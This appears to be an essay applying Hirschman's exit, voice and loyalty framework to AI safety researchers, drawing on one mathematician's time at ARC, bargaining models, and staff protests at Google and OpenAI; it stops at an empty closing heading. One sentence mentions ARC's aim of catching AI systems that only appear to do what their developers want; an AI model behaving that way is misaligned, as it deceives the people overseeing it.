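# Hirschman's exit, voice and loyalty applied to research staff

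## Hirschman's framework and what it means for a research employee

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes how people respond when an organization they belong to or buy from disappoints them. They can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Loyalty is an attachment to the organization that affects which they choose. Scholars have since applied these terms to employees, emigrants, party members and parents choosing schools. The terms also fit researchers who work for an organization whose research program they do not believe in.

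David Matolcsi, one of them, worked as a mathematician at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, from October 2023 to January 2025. ARC looks for mathematical explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, and hopes to use them to catch AI systems that only appear to do what their developers want. In *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, Matolcsi recalls being very skeptical from the beginning. He justified staying by telling himself that either ARC's leaders would convince him the program was sound, or he would show that it wasn't and free a group of smart people for other work. After half a year, the same arguments kept recurring. Eight months in, two visiting friends noticed that he derailed the conversation whenever they asked about his research. He now thinks he should have quit then, but he stayed for another seven months.

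His explanation is mostly about jobs. He was bad at coding, the few other places where a mathematician could work on AI safety looked even less promising to him than ARC, and he was afraid he would find nothing else to do. But when he finally applied elsewhere, he got offers from the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for AI models, and from the British government's AI safety institute. He thought a third offer, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, was more likely than not.

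Fear of his employer seems to have played little part. Matolcsi describes his colleagues as kind and receptive to his doubts. After he left, ARC supported him while he wrote a long critique of its plans, then recommended the critique on its own blog. This is one person's memory, written with some shame and from a job he likes better, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general. It is still an unusually clear illustration, because little besides a bad view of the alternatives kept him there.

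### What Hirschman was trying to explain

Firms, schools and political parties all sometimes do their work badly, and many of these lapses can be repaired. Economists of Hirschman's time mostly left the problem to competition, in which a failing firm loses its customers and closes, and a better firm takes its place. Hirschman thought this wasteful and wanted to know how managers find out that something has gone wrong while they can still fix it.

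Hirschman was bothered that Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even though trucks competed with them for freight. He came to suspect that competition had reduced the pressure on the railways to improve, contrary to the textbook view. The shippers with the most to complain about had moved to the roads, public money covered the lost revenue, and the remaining customers did not complain enough to get anything repaired. He saw the same danger in schools. If the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the public school loses the people who could have told it where it was failing.

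Hirschman began with customers because they offer exit in its simplest form. A buyer who dislikes one brand switches to another without explaining why, so the firm sees only that sales have fallen. For this signal to be useful, he argued, a firm needs some alert customers, who warn it by leaving early, and some inert ones, whose money keeps it going while it fixes the problem. If every customer were alert, the firm would fail before its managers had worked out what was wrong.

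Managers learn more from voice than from exit, because a complaint usually comes with a reason. But complaining takes effort and may not change anything. Hirschman defined voice broadly, as any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs instead of escaping it. In a research organization, voice includes a skeptical question at a seminar, a memo to the board and an open letter signed by half the staff.

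Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is attachment that makes a member stay when an unattached person would leave. It is different from obedience or agreement. He expected loyal members to complain more than others, since people who don't intend to leave have a reason to get things fixed. Workplace researchers have disputed this for employees. A manager may take criticism as a sign of disloyalty, and an employee who knows this and cares about the organization may say nothing.

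### From declining quality to disagreement

For a doubting researcher, the equivalent of a product's declining quality is a growing gap between what the organization does and what the researcher thinks it should do. Hirschman makes this substitution himself in chapter 7 of the book, where he follows a member whose disagreement with an organization's policies steadily widens. The member first starts to object, and later reaches the point where someone with no attachment would leave. A loyal member stays past that point, objects harder, perhaps threatens to leave, and leaves only later. Hirschman measures loyalty by the distance between these two points of departure.

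By his own account, Matolcsi stayed at ARC for his last seven months mostly because he believed no other job was available, not out of loyalty. Someone with the same belief and no attachment to ARC would have stayed too. He did enjoy working there, so attachment may have contributed, but we can't separate the two reasons from his recollections. The same difficulty comes up with almost any employee who stays on unhappily.

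Hirschman could usually assume that quality had fallen. In research, people often disagree about whether anything is wrong, and the doubter may be the one who is mistaken. Matolcsi acknowledges this possibility, writing that either ARC's direction is fundamentally unsound or he failed to grasp some of the basics after more than a year of trying. One reply to his account rejected that choice, saying that his objections concerned finer details several layers down in the argument. ARC also had not declined while he was there. He doubted it at the start and at the end, but gradually lost his reason for staying despite the doubt.

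Disagreements also differ in how much they put in question:

- **Method.** A researcher may accept the goal and dispute how to reach it. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, pressed ARC on facts that a model simply picks up from its data, such as "Obama" coming after "Barack", and that no analysis of the model's computations would explain. An ARC researcher answered that the group would do better to work out explanations for purely computational behavior first. After more thought and some discussion with others, the same researcher conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem, and that it was worth working on both in parallel to some extent.
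- **The whole agenda.** An agenda here means the research questions and methods on which an organization or team has staked its work. Matolcsi's larger claim was that ARC's was probably not viable, though he thought some useful technique might still fall out of it along the way.
- **The organization's existence.** A safety researcher at a company that builds the most capable AI models may conclude that nobody should be building them. Better research plans do not answer that complaint.

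An experiment or a patient colleague can often settle a dispute about method. A dispute about the agenda is harder on everyone, because staff were usually hired to pursue that agenda, and conceding that it is wrong may mean conceding that they have the wrong skills. An employee who thinks the organization should not exist is asking for something its managers will almost never grant.

### How an employee differs from a customer

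Unlike a customer, a researcher helps to produce the thing they doubt, so their doubt can make it worse. Shortly after joining, Matolcsi volunteered to write public explanations of ARC's plans. He kept putting it off because he could never present the plans in a way that sounded right to Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, the two colleagues with the fullest picture of them. He believes this is a big part of why ARC published so little about its agenda in those years. Disappointed employees can also quietly work less, which later researchers called neglect and added to Hirschman's terms. When a doubting researcher resigns, the organization loses their labor and also the person who may best understand the fault.

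An employer can also dismiss an employee, whereas a shop can do little to a customer who complains. An employee who uses voice to avoid leaving may therefore lose the job anyway. How much this matters depends on what would follow dismissal, which would be an inconvenience for someone who already had three other job offers.

A customer who leaves stops paying, while an employee who leaves gives up a salary for something uncertain. Some years after the book, Hirschman remarked that in it he had treated exit as generally costless except where loyalty was present, and voice as costly. For research staff the reverse is often true, since resigning means losing an income, while raising a doubt over lunch at a friendly organization means an awkward afternoon.

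Four terms describe what ties a researcher to a job.

The *outside option* is the best position a researcher could realistically take after leaving. Its value depends partly on pay and, for people who entered the field because they worry about AI, on the chance of doing something useful. Matolcsi's outside option in his last months at ARC was something like the European AI Office job, though he didn't know it. People act on the outside option they believe they have, and a researcher who has never applied anywhere may be badly wrong about it.

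The *price of entry* is what a member gave up to join. It is high for a mathematician who spent years mastering techniques that one program needs and turned down a career in finance to use them. Staying recovers none of it, so a strictly forward-looking person would ignore it. Hirschman thought that actual members do take it into account, and that a severe initiation changes how they see the organization.

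The *price of exit* is what a member loses by leaving. An engineer on a work visa who quits may lose unvested shares and, soon after, the right to live in the country.

*Captive staff* are people whose outside option is much worse than their present job, such as a theorist whose specialty only two or three groups in the world would hire for. Having a lot to lose by leaving does not make someone captive. A well-known engineer may forfeit a fortune in shares by resigning and still be wanted by every competitor. Matolcsi believed he was captive, and behaved accordingly, until applying for other jobs changed his mind.

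### Two kinds of employer

ARC is a *single-agenda organization*, a research group that hired most of its staff to pursue one program. In *Returning to ARC*, written when he returned as executive director, Christiano (2026) says the program rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. He thinks the work is worth doing because success would greatly reduce the danger of an AI takeover.

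Given these numbers, a researcher who expects ARC to fail may agree completely with its director. The researcher disagrees once they think the chance of success is nearer zero, or that the same people would do more good elsewhere, and colleagues may not notice the change.

In such a group there is usually no other team to transfer to, and there are very few people to whom an employee can voice objections. Matolcsi took his to Christiano and Xu because they did most of the thinking about the big picture. Kwa (2023), in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, describes a similar concentration at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety nonprofit, where a handful of researchers spent one week in six talking with their mentor, Nate Soares, for about four hours a day. A single agenda can still change a good deal. ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports that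 much of what it now considers central appears in neither of the two earlier public accounts of its work, one of which is Matolcsi's critique. In a 2026 reply to the critique, a researcher who had come back to ARC says that the group has dropped some of the ideas Matolcsi attacked and that its answers are now bolder and easier to prove wrong. This suggests that some of what Matolcsi failed to understand was not yet clear to anyone, though it does not show that he was right about the agenda as a whole.

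The other setting is the safety team inside a *frontier lab*, a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Safety researchers there are one group among many, and they may think well of their own team's research while objecting to what the company does with its models. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built human-level AI, an objection to the company's conduct rather than to a research method. A lab is large enough for a dissatisfied researcher to change teams, which is a partial form of exit. Its staff also tend to have skills that other companies want, and shares they would not want to lose. Captive staff are therefore probably more common in single-agenda organizations, and high prices of exit more common in labs, with plenty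 of exceptions.

### One cause, three possible responses

Hirschman's reasoning suggests that a researcher who doubts the agenda but has nowhere good to go will argue. Without the option of exit, voice is the only way left to improve matters, and people who must live with an organization's choices have the most reason to fight over them. But the lack of alternatives also makes dismissal frightening, which is a reason to keep quiet. And someone who will spend years on a project regardless would have an easier time if they believed in it, and might end up defending it to others with conviction.

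If a poor outside option can lead to argument, silence or defense, we can't use it to predict a researcher's response without knowing which conditions lead to each. One person can also respond in more than one way, as Matolcsi did during his fifteen months. He argued with Christiano and Xu, and by his account questioning them took up most of his working time. He usually avoided the subject with outsiders. He also gave himself a justification for staying that he later called in large part motivated reasoning, although he never talked himself into believing in the agenda.

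He doesn't assume that the colleagues who stayed share his motives. He says some of them rate ARC's chances higher than he does, and others work on narrower questions and can reasonably defer to someone else on the larger ones. An outside observer would have trouble distinguishing any of them from a researcher who has given up objecting, or from one who has come to believe in the work because leaving seemed impossible.

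## How outside job offers change whether staff speak and whether they are heard

A researcher's job prospects affect whether the researcher thinks a doubt is worth raising and whether the director acts on it. In chapter 7 of his book, Hirschman argued that members who can easily leave are less willing to use voice, but are more likely to get their way if they do, because the people in charge know they might go.

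Hirschman reconciled these two propositions by arguing that voice works best when members can leave but would not do so at the first disappointment. In a one-party state, for example, unhappy members have nowhere to go and the leaders can ignore them. Where there are many parties, members drift to a neighboring one instead of trying to change their own. He therefore expected the liveliest internal argument in two-party systems. In a 1974 paper, Hirschman conceded that this was too simple. The political scientist Val Lorwin had pointed out to him that Belgium and the Netherlands had many parties, but that religion or language set them so far apart that switching was hard. The distance to the nearest alternative therefore matters more than the number of alternatives. For a mathematician at ARC, one other group that wants theorems may be a more realistic alternative than ten software companies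 with vacancies.

The same paper mentions some early evidence that easy exit weakens voice. J. S. MacDonald found that in rural Italy before the First World War, the socialist vote and labor militancy were high in provinces with little emigration and low in provinces with a lot. He traced the difference to land tenure and the way farming was organized, so emigration may not have been the cause. In Columbus, Ohio, John Orbell and Toru Uno found that Black residents were more likely to respond to neighborhood problems with voice than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman would predict this if housing discrimination left Black residents fewer places to move to. Unlike staff, though, residents who complain about their neighborhood don't risk retaliation from an employer.

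### From the first objection to the resignation

Hirschman drew the loyal member's delayed departure as a diagram, with disagreement on the horizontal axis and the amount of voice on the vertical.

When a researcher is slowly losing faith in the agenda, their voice begins with a first objection and gradually grows stronger. It strengthens faster once they have stayed past the point where a colleague with no loyalty to the organization would have resigned. If they then threaten to leave, it strengthens sharply because the same complaint suddenly carries more weight. Their voice ends when they resign.

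The researcher threatens to leave before being ready to go. A director who knew exactly how attached the researcher was could ignore the threat. It can still work if the director doesn't know this, or expects the disagreement to keep growing until the researcher does leave.

Hirschman's line also never falls before the member leaves, so it omits the case of a researcher who hides a serious complaint for fear of losing the job. To account for that fear, we need to include both the chance of dismissal and the outside option in the same calculation.

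### A small model

Suppose the researcher can put a rough number on each outcome, counting pay, friends and the worth of the work. Staying is worth S under the present agenda and R if the organization reforms it, and the outside option is worth E. Speaking takes time and causes strain, which together reduce the value of any outcome by c. Speaking has a chance p of bringing about the reform and a chance r of getting the researcher dismissed, and the two cannot both happen.

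If E is below S, a researcher who keeps quiet will stay and get S. One who speaks gets R with probability p, E with probability r, and S otherwise, and pays c in every case. Speaking is the better choice when

p(R − S) > c + r(S − E).

If E is above S, the researcher will leave unless something changes, so keeping quiet is worth E. Speaking first brings R with probability p and E otherwise, less c. It is worth doing when

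p(R − E) > c.

The chance of dismissal has dropped out, since dismissal only sends the researcher to the job they were about to take.

Let S = 4, R = 10 and c = 1. A researcher who would not really leave has a 0.2 chance of changing the agenda by argument alone. The chance is 0.5 for a researcher who would leave and whose director knows it.

| Outside option (E) | Chance of dismissal (r) | Chance of success (p) | Expected gain from speaking | Expected cost | What the researcher does |
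|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 | 1 | Speaks, by a small margin |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 | Stays and keeps quiet |
| 5 | 0 or 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 1 | Speaks, and leaves if refused |
| 9 | 0 or 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 | Leaves without speaking |

The researcher with the worst job prospects stops speaking up once the risk of dismissal exceeds 10%. The researcher with a slightly better job waiting speaks up with some force. The one with a much better job waiting stays silent, since even complete success would make the current job only 1 better than the new one.

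Hirschman's claim that easier exit makes people less willing to speak holds in this model only when E is above S. In that range, the net gain from speaking falls from 1.5 at E = 5 to zero at E = 8. When E is below S and dismissal is possible, better offers make people more willing to speak. With r at 0.2, a silent researcher whose outside option rises from 2 to 3.5 starts to speak, because she has less to lose from dismissal. If there is no risk of dismissal, the outside option makes no difference until it is worth more than the present job. Employee surveys that look for a single effect of job alternatives on voice may therefore be averaging positive and negative effects.

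The strong voice at E = 5 depends entirely on the assumption that a credible threat raises p. If p stays at 0.2, the expected gain is 1, which only equals the cost. We don't know whether real directors respond this way, and some may stop listening to a person they expect to lose. A director may also give in to a threat without being persuaded, for example by giving the researcher a project of their own and leaving the agenda unchanged.

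Two other assumptions matter less but could easily be wrong. I assumed that a dismissed researcher can take the same job as one who resigns. If new employers are wary of people who have been fired, even staff with good offers have reason to fear dismissal. I also assumed that researchers place no value on a reform that comes after they leave. Someone who thinks the agenda is dangerous would still want it changed, and might speak even at E = 9.

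Matolcsi thought he had nowhere else to go and had little fear of his employer, so he belongs near the first row of the table. But he spent most of his working time arguing, and the first row predicts weaker voice than that. The most likely explanation is that c was small for him, because questioning the plan was close to being his job.

### What makes a director give way

The small model takes p as given. Game theorists have tried to derive it from the interests of the person who has to respond. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) is about a government and a citizen, but it applies equally well to a lab director and a researcher.

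In their game the director has already taken something worth 1 from the researcher, say by canceling a project. The researcher can leave for a payoff of E, put up with the loss for a payoff of 0, or complain, which lowers the researcher's payoff by c. If the researcher complains, the director either restores the project or ignores the complaint. An ignored researcher then chooses whether to leave. Keeping the researcher is worth L to the director.

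In the last move, an ignored researcher leaves only if E is above 0. If the director knows the researcher would stay, ignoring the complaint brings 1 + L (1 from the cancellation and L from keeping the researcher), while restoring the project brings only L, so the director ignores the complaint. If the researcher would leave, ignoring the complaint brings 1 and restoring the project brings L, so the director restores it only if L is greater than 1. A complaint therefore succeeds only when the researcher can credibly leave and the director depends on the researcher.

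In this game, a researcher needs both a good outside offer and a director who would not want to lose them, although many people who write about bargaining treat the offer as power in itself. An engineer with five offers gets nothing by threatening to leave a director who would be happy to hire a replacement. A theorist whom the group could never replace also gets nothing if nobody else would hire them. I suspect the theorist's position is common in specialized research, because the same years of training can make a person indispensable to one group and useless to others. Hirschman discussed a similar case in 1974, in which a firm has spent time and money teaching a supplier to make a special part. Both sides lose if they separate, and he thought this made voice more attractive to each of them. In the game, this mutual dependence is less reassuring because the supplier can no longer credibly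 threaten to leave.

In the small model's terms, Clark and colleagues set p to either 0 or 1. The researcher with E = 2 then has no reason to speak, even in a perfectly safe job. The researcher with E = 9 is indifferent between speaking and leaving even when certain of winning, and would leave in silence with any better offer. Their example is wealthy parents who could force a public school to reform but send their children to a private one instead.

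The game in Clark and colleagues gives captive staff no chance of being heard because it assumes that the leader caused the harm on purpose and profits from it, so news of the harm changes nothing. Hirschman had in mind an accidental decline that managers would want to fix if they knew about it. A research agenda is somewhere in between. The director chose it deliberately, but usually wants it to work, and would want to hear that an important lemma is false. In the 1974 paper Hirschman gave particular weight to cases where the provider doesn't know how to do the job either. His example was day care for small children, where demand had grown before anyone understood what good care consisted of, so a parent's complaint could help the center work that out. Much of AI safety research looks like this to me, which is why I gave the captive researcher a chance of 0.2. For a dispute about whether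 a company should build a more capable model at all, the assumption of deliberate harm seems closer to the truth.

If the game starts with the leader deciding whether to take anything, the complaints disappear, because a director who depends on people who can leave doesn't cancel their projects. The most powerful researchers may therefore never complain, and an outsider who counted objections would conclude that they had no influence. Resignations without complaint are also hard to interpret. The researcher may have known that the director would not give in, or may have had an offer so good that arguing wasn't worthwhile.

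All this assumes that each side knows the other's position. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* also considers what happens when one side doesn't. If the leader can't tell who would really leave, people with no alternatives can complain alongside people who have them and sometimes win the same concession, so those without alternatives do best to keep quiet about their prospects. Leaders gain nothing when staff are unsure whether the leader values them. A researcher with a good offer may then simply take it, and the director loses someone they would have changed the agenda to keep.

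### When staff have to organize first

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) treats voice mainly as a group organizing to bargain with its leader. The group has to bear the cost of organizing before the bargaining starts. If the members don't organize, the leader offers them just enough to stop them from leaving. If they organize, the group and the leader split evenly whatever they save by staying together.

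In an invented example, the total at stake is 1. If the staff leave, they get 0.2 and the director gets 0.2, so staying together saves 0.6. Unorganized staff who stay get only the 0.2 they could get by leaving, while organized staff also get half of the 0.6, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose better job offers raise the value of leaving to 0.6. Unorganized staff then get 0.6, and organized staff get 0.7, because only 0.2 is left to split. If organizing uses up 0.2, staff with poor offers will organize, because it raises their share by 0.3, but staff with good offers will not, because they would gain only 0.1.

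This example illustrates both of Hirschman's propositions. Good offers would give an organized group a better bargain, 0.7 instead of 0.5, but they also make the group less likely to organize. Silence in this model can be a sign of comfort, since the silent staff with good offers end up with 0.6, twice what the vocal staff have left after their campaign.

The director's fallback also matters. If losing the staff with poor offers would leave the director with 0.5 instead of 0.2, organizing would gain them only 0.15, less than it costs, so they would keep quiet. Gehlbach suggests this helps explain why many Russian workers in the 1990s quietly accepted long wage delays. The delays were concentrated among firms that dominated their local labor markets and had little to fear from people quitting.

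The model also implies that loyalty can leave staff worse off. Suppose attachment to colleagues lowers the value of leaving from 0.6 to 0.2. The staff now organize, as Hirschman said loyal members would, and are left with 0.3 after the cost of organizing. Without the attachment, they would have had 0.6 without organizing. Gehlbach distinguishes this reluctance to leave from loyalty that makes people more willing to fight for the organization, which lowers the cost of organizing and can leave them better off. An employer who often talks about the mission may be encouraging either kind of loyalty, and would presumably prefer the reluctance to leave.

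In the model, leaders always gain by making it harder for staff to organize. Making it harder to leave can help or hurt leaders, because it takes less to satisfy staff who can't easily leave, but those staff are also more likely to organize.

The two models give different results for staff who have no outside option. In Gehlbach's model, they would still get 0.4 by organizing against a director whose fallback is 0.2, because Gehlbach assumes that the leader bargains with organized staff and gives them a share. In Clark and colleagues' model, they would get nothing, because the leader can refuse and wait to see who leaves. Staff who cannot leave would have to get their power from making refusal harmful to the leader, and neither model covers in much detail how they might do that.

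Both articles look at East Germany in 1989, but their explanations are hard to reconcile. After Hungary opened its border with Austria, tens of thousands of East Germans left, and many of those who remained began to protest. Clark and colleagues argue that the open border made protest worthwhile by giving citizens their first credible exit since 1961. In Gehlbach's model, easier exit alone should have reduced protest, so his explanation requires some other change. He suggests that protest may have become less dangerous after the Soviet Union failed to intervene in Poland and Hungary, that the leaders may have begun to mind losing people, or that the exodus may have revealed how weak the state had become. I don't think we can decide between these accounts from one episode, but it shows how easily a change in exit options can coincide with a change in the risk of speaking. The same could happen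 at a lab if a rival starts hiring during a leadership crisis.

### Why a director might believe someone who can leave

*Cheap Talk with an Exit Option* (Shimizu, 2016) treats voice as a way of telling the leader something new, which neither of the earlier models does. An employee knows how serious a problem is, the employer doesn't, and the employee can say anything without direct penalty. But the two want different things. Suppose a researcher always wants to move more people off the agenda than the director does, even when they agree on the facts. The researcher then has a reason to exaggerate, so the director has a reason to discount what the researcher says. If the size of the problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the researcher's preferred correction is always larger than the director's by 0.25 or more, no useful information gets through.

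Suppose the researcher can leave after seeing the director's decision. If the researcher is close to leaving anyway, and the director badly wants to prevent it, the director will choose something near what the researcher wants. The researcher then has little reason to exaggerate, because an accurate report already leads to that choice. In the limit, communication in Shimizu's model is almost perfect.

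This is a better explanation than fear for why p would rise with a credible threat, since the director has grounds to believe the complaint. But to get accurate complaints, the director has to make a larger correction than they would have chosen. A good outside offer also adds nothing to a researcher's credibility if the director doesn't much mind losing them.

### When speaking is its own reward

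So far, this section has treated speaking up as a burden or, at best, as no burden. In the 1974 paper Hirschman said that he had been too timid about this in the book. He changed his mind after the 1970 protests over the American invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University, because people plainly weren't treating protest as a chore. He argued that working for a cause can be the closest available substitute for seeing it succeed, and that people who can't be sure of the outcome can at least be sure of having taken part.

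He expected this mostly where the public interest is at stake. Customers will leave a food company if its product tastes worse, but they will complain if the product is a health hazard. He also gave the example of shareholders, whom Wall Street usually advised to sell their stock if they disliked the management. When the complaint was about pollution or racial discrimination, large investors such as universities more often kept their shares and pressed the company to change.

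In the small model, this means c can shrink or turn negative. If the satisfaction of having spoken is worth 0.6, the net cost falls from 1 to 0.4, and every researcher in the table speaks. The captive researcher who faces a 20% risk of dismissal now has an expected gain of 1.2 against a cost of 0.8. The researcher with E = 9 raises the objection before leaving, because the gain of 0.5 now exceeds the net cost. If the satisfaction is worth more than 1 and the job is safe, people will speak even when they are sure nobody will listen.

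A researcher probably gets little of this satisfaction from saying that the group has chosen a clumsy proof technique, but may get a lot from saying that the company is endangering the public. So the same person, with the same job offers, could keep quiet about the first and speak up about the second.

If we can't measure the satisfaction of speaking up, it can explain almost anything. When a researcher who can't leave speaks, we can say they found it rewarding, and when they stay silent, we can say it wasn't rewarding enough. Hirschman said that the taste for public action is much less stable than the taste for apples over pears. To use the idea for prediction, we would need to know in advance which disputes staff regard as matters of conscience, and then see whether job prospects have less effect on whether they speak in those disputes.

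## Staff with good outside offers who press for change together

A company that can easily replace one engineer may be unable to replace many at once, so engineers who are ready to leave together can make a credible threat that one alone could not. Suppose a project worth 10 to the company depends on 20 engineers, and replacing any one of them costs 0.5. The engineers want a change that would cost the director 3. The director will refuse if only one threatens to leave, because replacing that engineer costs less than the change. If 15 are ready to leave in the same week, the director will make the change, because their departure would stop the project and lose the company all 10.

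This works only if the skills are scarce. If the company could quickly replace all 15 at a cost of 0.1 each, losing them would cost 1.5, and the director would refuse them too.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gave two reasons why AI researchers had recently won several disputes over the use of their work. They were scarce, and they had a strong shared culture, since many attended the same few conferences and knew one another. In one of these disputes, in April 2018, 50 people signed a pledge to stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected one of its centers of working on autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would do no such work.

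Belfield began with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that there weren't enough researchers to go around and that "researchers individually have a lot of power". Hassabis was recommending exit. Belfield was more interested in what researchers could achieve by staying and organizing, and drew on the study of trade unions to examine this.

In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued that a union acts as a monopoly that raises its members' pay, but also gives workers a "collective voice". This idea, which built on Hirschman's, was that workers could together get a problem fixed without quitting. Freeman and Medoff thought this took an organization because a safer workshop benefits everyone in it, including those who kept quiet, while a worker who complains alone takes all the risk. They also expected organized workers to ask for different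 things. Without a union, a firm learns what to offer mainly from the workers it is about to lose, who tend to be young and mobile, whereas a union has to satisfy its typical member, who may not have a better job to go to.

Freeman and Medoff saw collective voice mostly as a substitute for quitting, and they found that union members quit less often. But Belfield's researchers had almost no unions, and the chance that they might quit gave their complaints much of their force. A theorist whom nobody else would hire can still gain from a campaign by mobile colleagues, since any change they win to the research agenda also applies to the theorist. But the director is afraid of losing the colleagues with offers, so those colleagues probably have the most say over what the campaign demands.

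Belfield considered five conditions that decide how well workers can bargain, and judged that four favored AI staff. Their companies' products needed constant upkeep, and many of the companies sold to the public and so worried about bad publicity. Replacements were hard to find, and no lab could carry on with a skeleton crew. Demand for talent exceeded supply, and staff had shown they were willing to act together. The fifth condition, the legal and institutional setting, was unfavorable because tech workers were rarely in unions and had often signed agreements that restricted what they could say, even after leaving. Belfield was unsure how long the scarcity of talent would last, because universities were training more researchers every year and it was unclear whether demand would grow faster.

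### The market for leading researchers in 2026

Demand for the best-known researchers has stayed strong. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes a small group of people who move between the leading labs almost at will. Google lost two of its most prominent researchers in one month, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Meta spent heavily on recruits for its superintelligence team, and several soon left. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave Thinking Machines, a well-funded startup, and reportedly returned to OpenAI.

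According to Axios, top researchers want computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to use their preferred technical approach, as well as money. Disputes over a lab's agenda are about these same things, so a lab that wants to keep such people has a reason to listen to them before they complain.

Some of these researchers told Axios that their expertise might lose its premium once AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. In Belfield's terms, a lab could then carry on with a skeleton crew. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). This doesn't yet make its engineers replaceable. For a while, the few people who can direct many AI agents may be more valuable than before, because each departure stops more work.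 If the agents later need little direction, a whole staff that carried out a threat to leave might delay the lab by only a few weeks.

Researchers who expect this have a reason to use their power soon. They also have a reason to take the best-paid job available and avoid trouble, and the same person could easily feel both motives.

Demand from rival labs also gives staff more leverage in some disputes than in others. A researcher who wants a different training method can credibly threaten to use it at a competitor. A researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast would find it hard to make a similar threat, because joining a competitor would help it move faster. The more relevant alternative for that person is a job outside the leading labs, usually with less money and much less computing power.

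### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a US Defense Department program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on it. By April, Belfield reports, 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter against it. They wanted Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building technology for war. The signers were under 4% of the roughly 85,000 people Google's parent company employed at the time.

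The staff didn't threaten to resign as a group, but about a dozen did resign. Management had to guess how many others might follow, and whether the researchers it hoped to recruit would go elsewhere. Newspapers also reported on the letter, which mattered because the company depends on the public using its products.

In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a much larger military cloud contract. Belfield suggests that Google's managers and the government had thought they were the only two parties to the deal and had not expected to need the employees' consent.

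The timing makes it very likely that the protest caused the June decision. But the concession was fairly cheap. Google's executives told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, a tiny sum for the company, although some executives hoped it would lead to far more. Google also let the contract run to its end instead of canceling it as the letter had demanded.

In August 2018, Google staff learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and circulated another letter. Two of them complained that relying on employees to stop each dubious project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. This protest was larger than the one against Maven, but it was about working conditions rather than what Google built.

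Google's staff won a policy on weapons in 2018, but they had no contract or union to hold the company to it after the protest died down, and Google dropped it in February 2025. A year later the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and Anthropic refused to permit domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Over 300 Google employees and over 60 OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse as well (Silberling, 2026, *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*). Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*.

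### OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, more than 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board, and the number soon passed 700. They demanded that Altman return and every director resign, and wrote that they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman was going to run. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter too, though as a director he had helped remove Altman three days earlier.

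Most employees who threaten to leave have different offers, or none, and would lose their colleagues by going. In this case, the signers said Microsoft had assured them there was a job for every OpenAI employee. That gave a good outside option to people no rival lab was trying to recruit, and it let the research teams move together. Anyone who stayed might have had few colleagues left. Many employees also had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

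Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

It isn't clear how many employees would have gone to Microsoft. *Business Insider* reported that December that many had not wanted to work there, and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. If so, part of the threat was a bluff, and the board could not tell how much of it was. According to the letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Directors who believed that would have had little to fear from mass resignations alone, but they still had a reason to settle, because the staff could have rebuilt most of the company inside Microsoft, where the board would have had no authority.

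The OpenAI staff's threat was far stronger than anything Google's staff had used against Maven, and it weakened a board that could have restrained the company. The board belonged to a nonprofit, owed its duty to humanity instead of investors, and had the legal power to overrule the company's commercial interests. After the letter, it was clear that the board could not easily use that power against a chief executive whom the staff supported.

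According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, so the employees were not exactly voting on safety. Some signers may have thought that OpenAI's sudden collapse, with the staff and their knowledge moving to Microsoft, was the more dangerous outcome. Still, anyone who expects powerful employees to make labs more careful has to account for this case. Most of Belfield's examples from before 2020 involved employees opposing something their company wanted to do, but in 2023 OpenAI's employees used the same scarcity to protect the company's leadership and, for many, their own shares.

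### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

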